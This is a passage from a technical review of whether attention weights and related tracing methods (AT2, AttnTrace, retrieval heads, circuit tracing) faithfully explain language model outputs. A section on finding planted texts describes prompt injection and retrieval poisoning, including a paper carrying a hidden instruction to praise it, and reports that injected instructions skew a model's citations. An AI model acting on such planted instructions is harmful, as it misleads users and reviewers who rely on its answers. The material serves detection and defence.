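Across the whole model, the zeros alone will rarely rule out a token's influence on the answer. If each position reads 2,048 others in one layer, and each of those has read 2,048 in the layer below, two layers already allow about 4.2 million routes, far more than the number of tokens the model can accept.

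DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the distribution of the main attention weights, so its selections can reproduce the faults of those weights. For instance, if the dense model gave a lot of weight to a sink, an indexer that imitated it well would select the sink.

DeepSeek's report on the model compares benchmark results and running costs with those of its dense predecessor. It doesn't test the selections as explanations. Good benchmark results show that a model can do without reading most tokens in each layer, but not that the selected tokens explain a particular answer. A direct test would block some of the selected tokens, separately block the same number of unselected ones, and see which change the answer more. The comparison should exclude sinks.

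### Gates that let a head contribute nothing

A head with nothing useful to read can put its weight on a sink. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads another way to contribute nothing. After the head has computed its weighted sum, the model multiplies the result by a gate:

output = g × Σ α(i) v(i),

where g contains numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current hidden state. A gate near zero silences the head wherever its attention went. In the models they trained, the share of attention on the first token fell sharply, and the extreme values in the hidden states became smaller too.

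The heat-maps of such a model are easier to look at because a sink no longer dominates them. But the attention weights alone don't show the effect of the gate. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "dreadful" and its gate is 0.02. The heat-map shows an intense read, but the word's vector is multiplied by only 0.018 when it enters the output. In an ordinary model, we can often tell that a head contributes nothing because it attends to the sink, whereas in a gated model we have to look at the gate.

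That is easy to fix, since the gate is an exact number from the same run. A trace should record the gate multiplied by the weight and the value vector. Qiu and colleagues mainly evaluated how well the models trained and performed, so their results don't establish that gated attention gives more faithful explanations. The gate also doesn't correct for mixing in earlier layers or compensation in later ones.

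### Weights hidden in a recurrence

State-space models have no attention weights to record, but we can calculate something similar. In simplified form, a state-space layer updates a hidden state and computes an output from it:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t),

y(t) = C(t) h(t).

B is the input map, A is the transition that determines how much of the old state survives, and C is the output map. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly turns the output into a weighted sum over all inputs so far. The weight on input i is

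weight(t, i) = C(t) × A(t) × A(t−1) × … × A(i+1) × B(i).

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) applies this calculation to Mamba, a state-space model whose maps depend on the current input.

If the matrices are replaced by single numbers, with both maps equal to 1 and a transition of 0.5, the latest input has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.25. These weights add up to 1.75, as the layer doesn't force them to sum to one. This is an advantage because the layer can give every input a small weight and needs no sink.

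The weights can also be negative, because the input and output maps can have either sign. If the input map for the oldest of the three inputs is −1, its weight becomes −0.25. A negative weight doesn't by itself make that input evidence against the prediction, because the input may also be negative, which would raise the layer's output, and later layers may make a higher output count for or against the prediction.

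The weights leave out an important kind of influence. A token can erase what came before it, because the transition depends on the current input. In the example, the weight on the oldest input is the product of the transitions at the two later inputs, 0.5 × 0.5. If the middle input sets its transition to 0, the oldest input's weight falls to 0, while the middle input's own weight stays at 0.5. A word such as "however" might matter mainly because it makes the model discard the previous clause, and its own weight wouldn't show this, though deleting the word would.

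Ali and colleagues tested the implicit weights by erasing parts of images in order of importance and measuring how the classifier's accuracy changed. The explanations for a Mamba image classifier were broadly comparable with similar ones for a vision transformer. This is useful evidence that the unrolled weights aren't arbitrary, but the doubts about erasure apply here too, and being comparable with transformer attention is not a high standard.

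There are practical problems as well. Each channel of a Mamba layer has its own set of implicit weights, so a large model has far more tables than a transformer, and averaging them discards their signs and sizes. A short convolution also mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, and a gate scales the result afterwards. For hybrid models, though, the calculation supplies the links that an attention trace leaves out when some layers are recurrent.

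### Memories with exact addresses

Some language models now contain a large table of learned vectors that they look up while processing text. In the memory layers that Meta scaled up in 2024, the model compares a query with many learned keys and reads the few slots that match best. DeepSeek's Engram (2026) uses a fixed hash function to turn the last few tokens into row numbers, so it can retrieve the vectors in those rows without searching. A gate that depends on the hidden state then controls how much of the result enters the model.

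The address in Engram is exact, and anyone with the text and the hash function can compute it. There is no softmax threshold to choose, and no doubt about which tokens led to the lookup. But because the addresses can be computed from the text, a log of them adds no information to it. The log would show, for example, that the phrase "Alexander the Great" occurred, which we could already see. To learn what the retrieved vectors contributed, we would need the vectors, the gate and the effect on later layers.

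We also can't tell what a slot means from its address. Unlike the cells of the simplified differentiable neural computer, the slots in a lookup table get their contents from gradient updates over the entire training run. No log links a slot to a single text, and several unrelated phrases can hash to the same slot. The slot for a famous name might hold facts about the person, or only a signal that the next word is likely to be a verb.

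We can test a slot by setting its vector to zero and checking which predictions change. This is cleaner than deleting words because the text stays the same, but the model may still have the slot's information in its other layers.

### Building the explanation into the training

Madsen and colleagues address the question of meaning directly in Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Just before the output, the model divides its hidden state into contributions from labelled concepts, such as sports or formal tone, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is then

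score = Σ (contributions of concepts) + remainder.

This sum is exact because the model computes its output that way, but the labels may be incomplete. In their own example, a variable labelled "sports" might also encode gender. The variable's contribution would still be correct, and removing it would have the predicted effect, but someone who read the label would misunderstand what the model had used.

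Steerling's input explanations come from masking a token and measuring how the score changes, not from its attention weights. The model was trained on masked text, so masked inputs resemble its training data, but masking can still miss a clue that another word duplicates.

Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept module adds only 4% to the parameters, but the approach required labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts. Judging by these figures, which are the company's own, the loss in performance seems tolerable at this size. However, a developer has to accept that loss before training starts. Nobody can add these guarantees to a finished model just by looking at its trace.

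## What do attention traces show in current large language models?

A developer who has to explain a finished model can still measure how well its attention weights predict the effect of an intervention. Since 2025, several groups have done this for language models with billions of parameters. Most of them wanted to know which part of a long prompt led the model to write a particular sentence. Their results are better than the 2019 experiments might suggest, but the best methods no longer use the raw weights from a single run.

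### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the model Phi-3.5-mini uses a report of an American football match to answer a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model writes that he made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it generates this sentence, a head in layer 19 attends to those three numbers in the report, but heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to words that seem unrelated to field goals. Averaging the weights over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

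Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head. The score of a source s, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × A(h, s),

where A(h, s) is the attention that head h gives to the tokens of s, added up over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to source A and 0.1 to source B, and another gives 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. Plain averaging puts B ahead, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the coefficients are 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the other, A leads by 0.55 to 0.17.

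Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, they let the model write an answer. They then hid a random subset of about half the sources, 32 times, by blocking attention to them in every layer and head, and recorded how probable the original answer remained each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources correlated as closely as possible with those probabilities (on a logit scale). This takes 64,000 runs of the model but has to be done only once per model.

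AT2 was tested on new examples with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. One measure was how far the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 did better than plain averaging on both, and also better than gradients. It came close to the usual alternative, which fits a new surrogate model for every answer and needs at least 32 runs to do so. AT2 also worked for a small reasoning model, where the sources included sentences from the model's own reasoning.

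Simply averaging attention over heads did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, it was accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Readers can't tell from a heat-map whether averaging is accurate for that model, so anyone who uses it should first compare the result with some ablations.

Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as one run of the model. This includes the time to recompute the attention weights, which is necessary because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table. Obtaining the weights therefore takes some extra computation that it didn't in 2019. Including training, AT2 requires less total computation than a method that needs 32 runs per answer only after about 2,000 answers, so it suits a company with a popular product better than someone investigating a single incident.

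AT2 was both trained and evaluated using ablations, so it shares their tendency to underrate repeated evidence. Its coefficients are also the same for every prompt. Because the score leaves out the value vectors, a head that copies names in one prompt and adds almost nothing in another counts equally in both. AT2 can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. On HotpotQA, where two passages hold the answer and most of the others are distractions, they kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by plain averaging or with a 32-run surrogate did. The result shows that AT2 is useful, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the ablations, because the passages that help a model the second time may not be the ones it relied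 on the first time.

### Finding planted texts

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of finding the text responsible for a successful attack on a language model. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that the model will read, which is called prompt injection, or plant false passages in a database from which the model draws its answers. In experiments on such attacks, researchers know part of the correct answer because they planted the texts themselves.

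Wang and colleagues' baseline averages the attention from the answer to each text over all tokens, heads and layers. One problem they saw is that attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes it. AttnTrace therefore averages the attention to only the five tokens that receive the most. These tokens look like attention sinks, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to collect information about the preceding sentence. If so, their weights are informative even though the heat-map highlights punctuation.

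The other problem is that when several texts support the same output, attention is split among them. Suppose one head gives 0.5 of its weight to a planted instruction, and another gives 0.3 to a harmless passage. Averaged over the two heads, the instruction scores 0.25 and the passage 0.15. If the attacker plants five copies, each might get only about 0.17 in the first head, which averages to 0.08, so the harmless passage scores higher than any copy. AttnTrace addresses this by running the model 30 times, each time on a random 40% of the texts, and averaging the scores. A sample contains two of the five copies on average, so each copy in it gets a larger share of the attention.

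The table gives each method's time per answer and its precision, which is the fraction of its top five texts that the attacker had planted. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. In the HotpotQA experiment, it read 50 passages, five of them false, so choosing at random would give a precision of 0.10.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Precision, false passages (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
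|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Even plain averaging of attention weights did far better than leave-one-out, a simple intervention that underrates repeated evidence. Attention weights underrate it less because the model can attend to all five planted copies.

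AT2 did better than plain averaging on all three datasets with planted instructions but worse on all three with false passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads differ between tasks, so coefficients learned on one kind of text may not transfer to another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the coefficients fairly robust to the choice of training data, but hadn't tested them on attacks. A developer would be wise to train AT2 on examples like those it will have to explain.

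AttnTrace was the most precise method on both datasets. For planted instructions, a much simpler test was nearly as good and took a fifth of the time. It shows the model one text at a time and checks how probable the output is, which works because a planted instruction can produce the output on its own. The test was less reliable for false passages, where AttnTrace's advantage was larger.

The answer key is also partial. If an attack succeeds, at least one of the planted texts must have contributed, but the model may have relied on one copy and ignored the other four. A perfectly faithful method would then identify only that copy and lose precision for leaving out the rest.

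Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the five texts that AttnTrace ranked highest and ran the model again. With a basic injected instruction on MuSiQue, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%. With false passages on the Natural Questions dataset, it fell from 49% to 4%, slightly below the 6% rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer without an attack. These results confirm that the texts mattered as a group, which is usually what an investigator wants to know.

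AttnTrace uses attention weights from 30 other runs on shorter prompts, so it is only loosely a trace of the original run. In this respect it resembles ablation, but it measures attention instead of a change in the output.

Later methods move further from raw weights. *OmniTrace* (2026) compares a version that weights late layers equally with one trained on ablation data. Training closes gaps in the untrained version's results, so the evidence was in the model's attention but not in those equally weighted layers. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an answer's log-probability changes when the prompt is masked, then works backwards to give each token a signed share of that change. On Qwen3-8B, it recovered more of the planted evidence than the rival method FlashTrace on six retrieval tasks, by 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points.

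Attention rollout, by contrast, did poorly in a recent test. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses prompts that begin with unrelated text and give the useful evidence later. A method's score rises when it credits the evidence and falls when it credits the unrelated text. Rollout scored between −0.52 and −0.39. This fits its known bias towards early tokens, though the test comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

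### Heads that copy from the context

AT2's coefficients show that some heads are more useful than others for attribution, but not what those heads do. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly specific account of what one kind of head, the retrieval head, does.

They hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating the needle. A head copies a token if the model writes that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is

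retrieval score = (needle tokens that the head copies) / (all tokens in the needle).

If the needle has ten tokens and the head attends to the right one at four of the ten steps, the head's score is 0.4. This test is stricter than checking whether the head attends to the needle, because the head must attend to the correct token as the model writes it.

In every model family tested, fewer than 5% of heads attended to the needed information in the text. In Llama-2-7B, 12 of these heads did so whatever the surrounding text, and the rest did so only in some contexts.

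When the researchers disabled the retrieval heads, the models failed to find the needle and made up answers instead. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads hardly affected retrieval. Disabling the retrieval heads also damaged step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to keep looking back at the question and its earlier steps, but it did less harm to performance on questions that a model could answer from memory.

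The comparison with random heads shows that the damage depended on which heads were disabled, not just how many. Other heads can't have fully compensated for the loss, or it would have had little effect. The attention patterns therefore correctly identified components that the models needed, which is better evidence than a heat-map that looks sensible.

The result describes how heads behave in general, however, and a single read is harder to interpret. A retrieval head may attend to a name in the prompt even when the model would have written the same name from memory. Disabling the head for that answer would help show whether the model relied on it. Failures are easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues saw the model invent answers while its retrieval heads attended to the first tokens of the text, which are typical sinks. When the heads known to do the copying aren't attending to the relevant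 passage, a developer has good reason to suspect that the answer didn't come from it.

A model can also use a passage without copying it word for word, as when it reads "born in 1950" and writes "aged 70 in 2020". In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) dropped the copying requirement and used a small number of realistic examples to find heads that attend from the question to the passages that help to answer it. Selecting passages by these heads' attention improved answers to questions that combine several facts. As with AT2's shortened prompts, this shows that the heads find relevant text, which isn't quite the same as showing that the model's original answer depended on it.

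In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) started from the model's answer and used relevance propagation to find the heads that contributed to it. They separated heads that draw on the prompt from those that supply stored knowledge about people and places. They then changed the attention weights of selected heads and showed that this could influence the answer. Changing the weights tests the attention itself, whereas disabling a head also removes everything else the head does.

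### When the model reads its own writing

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The answer may then depend on the prompt indirectly, through a chain of sentences in the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) points out that an attribution misses these indirect influences if it adds up only the direct ones from the prompt. Rollout tried to solve the same problem across layers, but here the intermediate steps are also text that a person can read.

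In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared attention with two interventions to find which sentences of a solution mattered most to the rest. The solutions were to difficult mathematics problems and came from a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters.

For the first intervention, they let the model continue from a given point 100 times. They compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. If the answers differed a lot, the sentence mattered. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model starts with 20, a tempting answer because the number has five digits and each stands for four binary digits. It reaches the correct answer, 19, after a sentence that proposes converting the number to decimal and checking. The rest of the solution depends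 on that sentence, although it contains no calculation.

The other intervention blocked all later attention to one sentence without changing the text. The measured effect was how much the model's predictions changed at the tokens of each later sentence.

For the attention trace, they looked for attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences from almost every later point in the solution, and called them receiver heads. The three methods broadly agreed on which kinds of sentence matter. Sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step had more influence and drew more attention from the receiver heads than sentences that carry out a calculation.

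The two interventions agreed much less about particular sentences. For pairs of sentences in 20 solutions, their rank correlation averaged about 0.20, rising to about 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking measures a direct effect on fixed text, while resampling lets the rest of the solution change. An early plan may shape the final answer through intermediate sentences even if the model never attends to the plan while writing the last sentence. But if two careful interventions agree this little, a trace can't agree closely with both, so anyone testing a trace has to decide which effect to compare it with.

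The problem is worse for agents, models that act through tools over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a conversation in which a customer cancels a flight and the model promises a full refund from the travel insurance. The promise depends on the health reason the customer gave and on an insurance field the model had looked up. The model combined the two in an intermediate message. A one-step attribution gives its highest score to the latest tool result, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance.

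Tang and colleagues apply the attribution repeatedly. They find the earlier turns that score highest for the promise, then do the same for each of those turns, and continue until they reach something the user wrote or an instruction to the model. Because the model didn't write the tool results, they go directly from a tool result to the message that called the tool. In one set of conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average with the two best attention-based scores (AT2 was among those they tried).

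The increase is partly automatic, since a longer search will visit more turns. But the links between turns also became 23 to 44 points more accurate on a measure that penalises false links. The answer key is a bigger problem. Language models produced it by reading the conversations and voting, and people reviewed a sample. It records where the information could have come from, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Also, GPT-4.1 wrote the model's messages in these conversations, while Tang and colleagues examined attention in smaller open models that were given the transcript. The result is a sensible account of where the promise came from, but confirming that GPT-4.1 took this route would require blocking reads in GPT-4.1 itself.

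According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlashTrace also follows influence back through generated text, but only for a limited number of steps. With any such method, an error in one step can make the search follow the wrong branch, so a long chain of plausible links can be less reliable than each link on its own.

### Why did the model attend there?

All of these methods take the attention weights as given. They can show that a model attended to option B in a multiple-choice question, but not why it didn't attend to option A, which readers will probably want to know. The method Anthropic published in March 2025 for mapping a model's computation doesn't explain this.

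The method, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute. The substitute's units, called features, often stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a word that ends a line. For a single prompt, an attribution graph then shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

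To get exact contributions, the researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. Each head then becomes a linear operation that carries information from one position to another with a known weight. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the final position through attention, but not why a head attended to Dallas, which the researchers list as a limitation. For some prompts, this leaves out the interesting part of the computation. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the right option and copying its letter, the graph shows the copying but not how the model chose that option.

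Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, took up this question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). A head's score for reading one position from another is the product of a query and a key, and each of these comes from the features active at its position. The score therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features. Leaving aside the part that the features fail to capture,

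score = Σ a(i) × b(j) × c(i, j),

where a(i) is the activity of feature i at the position that reads, b(j) is the activity of feature j at the position it reads from, and c(i, j) measures how well the head matches those two features.

Suppose that a feature for "an answer is needed here" has an activity of 2 at the end of a multiple-choice question. A feature for "correct answer" has an activity of 3 at option B and 0 at option A, and an attention head matches the two features with a strength of 0.5. This adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to B's score and nothing to A's. If all else is equal and the head reads only these two options, the softmax gives B about 95% of the weight. Kamath and colleagues report something close to this for multiple-choice questions. The attention weight shows that the model read B, and the features help explain why, since the model had already marked B as correct and the head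 gives more weight to options marked that way.

A later study from Anthropic, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text at a consistent width, which requires it to track how many characters fit on a line. Analysis of queries and keys shows that some heads compare the number of characters so far with the width of earlier lines, and attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. On a heat-map alone, this attention would look like another sink.

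These explanations also have gaps. The features only approximate the model, and a single score can depend on a great many feature pairs. The sum explains one position's score but not the scores of competing positions. Other heads may also carry the same information. Kamath and colleagues estimate how much of each connection in the graph runs through each head, which helps researchers choose which heads to examine.

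This kind of explanation makes testable predictions. If the "correct answer" feature draws attention to B, suppressing it there should move attention elsewhere, and boosting it at A should draw attention to A. A raw attention weight of 0.95 on B does not provide predictions this specific.

### What a citation or a retrieval log shows

Many products built on language models search a collection of documents and put the results into the prompt. They often log these documents, and the model may cite sources in its answer. Anyone can read both traces without knowing about attention heads. A log entry shows that a document was available to the model but not whether it had any effect, just as a memory cell's contents don't show that the network used them.

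A citation is a stronger claim, but the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document rather than producing the statement from memory and then looking for a document to match. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. A reader who finds the statement in the cited document has verified it, but has learned little about how the model arrived at it.

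Attackers can make a model's citations less reliable. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to cite the texts behind its output after an injected instruction had taken effect. Its citations had a precision of 0.21 to 0.25 on the three datasets, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for the plain average of its own attention weights. A stronger model might cite more accurately than this small one, but an injected instruction that can change a model's answer can also change what it cites.

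Checking a model's citations by ablation, which means removing a document and measuring how much the output changes, can mislead when the model already knows what the document says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a model that answers a programming question with a document in its prompt that says which version of a library supports a certain command. The document is relevant and correct, but the model also knows the fact from its training. Removing the document changes almost nothing, so ablation scores it as if it were irrelevant.

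Trinh and colleagues compared how four ablation-based methods ranked the passages of a prompt before and after further training taught a model their contents. For Llama-3-8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. They count the change as unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it when the model already knows the fact.

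If the score is meant to measure whether the text changed the output, a lower score after training is correct, since the model no longer needs the text. The two rankings also come from different models, so both could be faithful. Their practical warning is still sound, because a low score could mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that its content is already in the model's weights. A system that discards low-scoring passages may therefore remove what a reader needs to verify the answer.

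They tested no attention-based method. AT2 would probably have the same difficulty, because it learns to predict ablations. Raw attention may err in the opposite direction, by giving heavy weight to a document that the model reads but doesn't need. So if a document gets high attention but removing it doesn't change the answer, we can't tell whether the model took the fact from the document, from memory or from both. Changing the fact in the document is more informative. If the answer changes with it, the model can use the document, although it may treat a document that contradicts its memory differently from one that agrees with it.

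### Users of closed models can't read the attention

Reading attention weights requires access to a model's internals. People who use a closed model through a website or API get the text of its answer but not its attention weights. The OmniTrace paper lists this as a limitation of its method, and it also applies to AT2, retrieval heads and query-key explanations. In practice, only the company that runs a closed model can trace it, and outsiders have to trust the company's account.

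Users can't see a closed model's attention, so the usual workaround is to give the prompt and the closed model's answer to an open model and examine the open model's attention. AttnTrace identified instructions planted in MuSiQue prompts with a precision of 0.68 when Llama-3.1-8B processed outputs from GPT-5, and 0.69 when it processed its own. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. Ranking the segments by Llama's attention took 36 seconds and put the one with the instruction first.

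Llama's success as a substitute is useful, but it also suggests that the method detects texts that would account for the output in a model of this general kind, since Llama's attention weights can't record which texts GPT-5 used. A planted command to give a certain answer would account for that answer in nearly any model. Removing the texts that Llama's attention picked out cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero, so in these cases the substitute had found the cause. It would be less reliable where the models differ, for instance if the closed model had learned a fact in training that the open one had to take from the prompt.

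Users of a closed model can still delete a passage from the prompt or change a fact in it, ask again several times, and compare the answers. This takes many queries, and it misses the influence of passages that repeat one another unless the user removes them together. But it gives more direct evidence about the closed model than another model's attention does.
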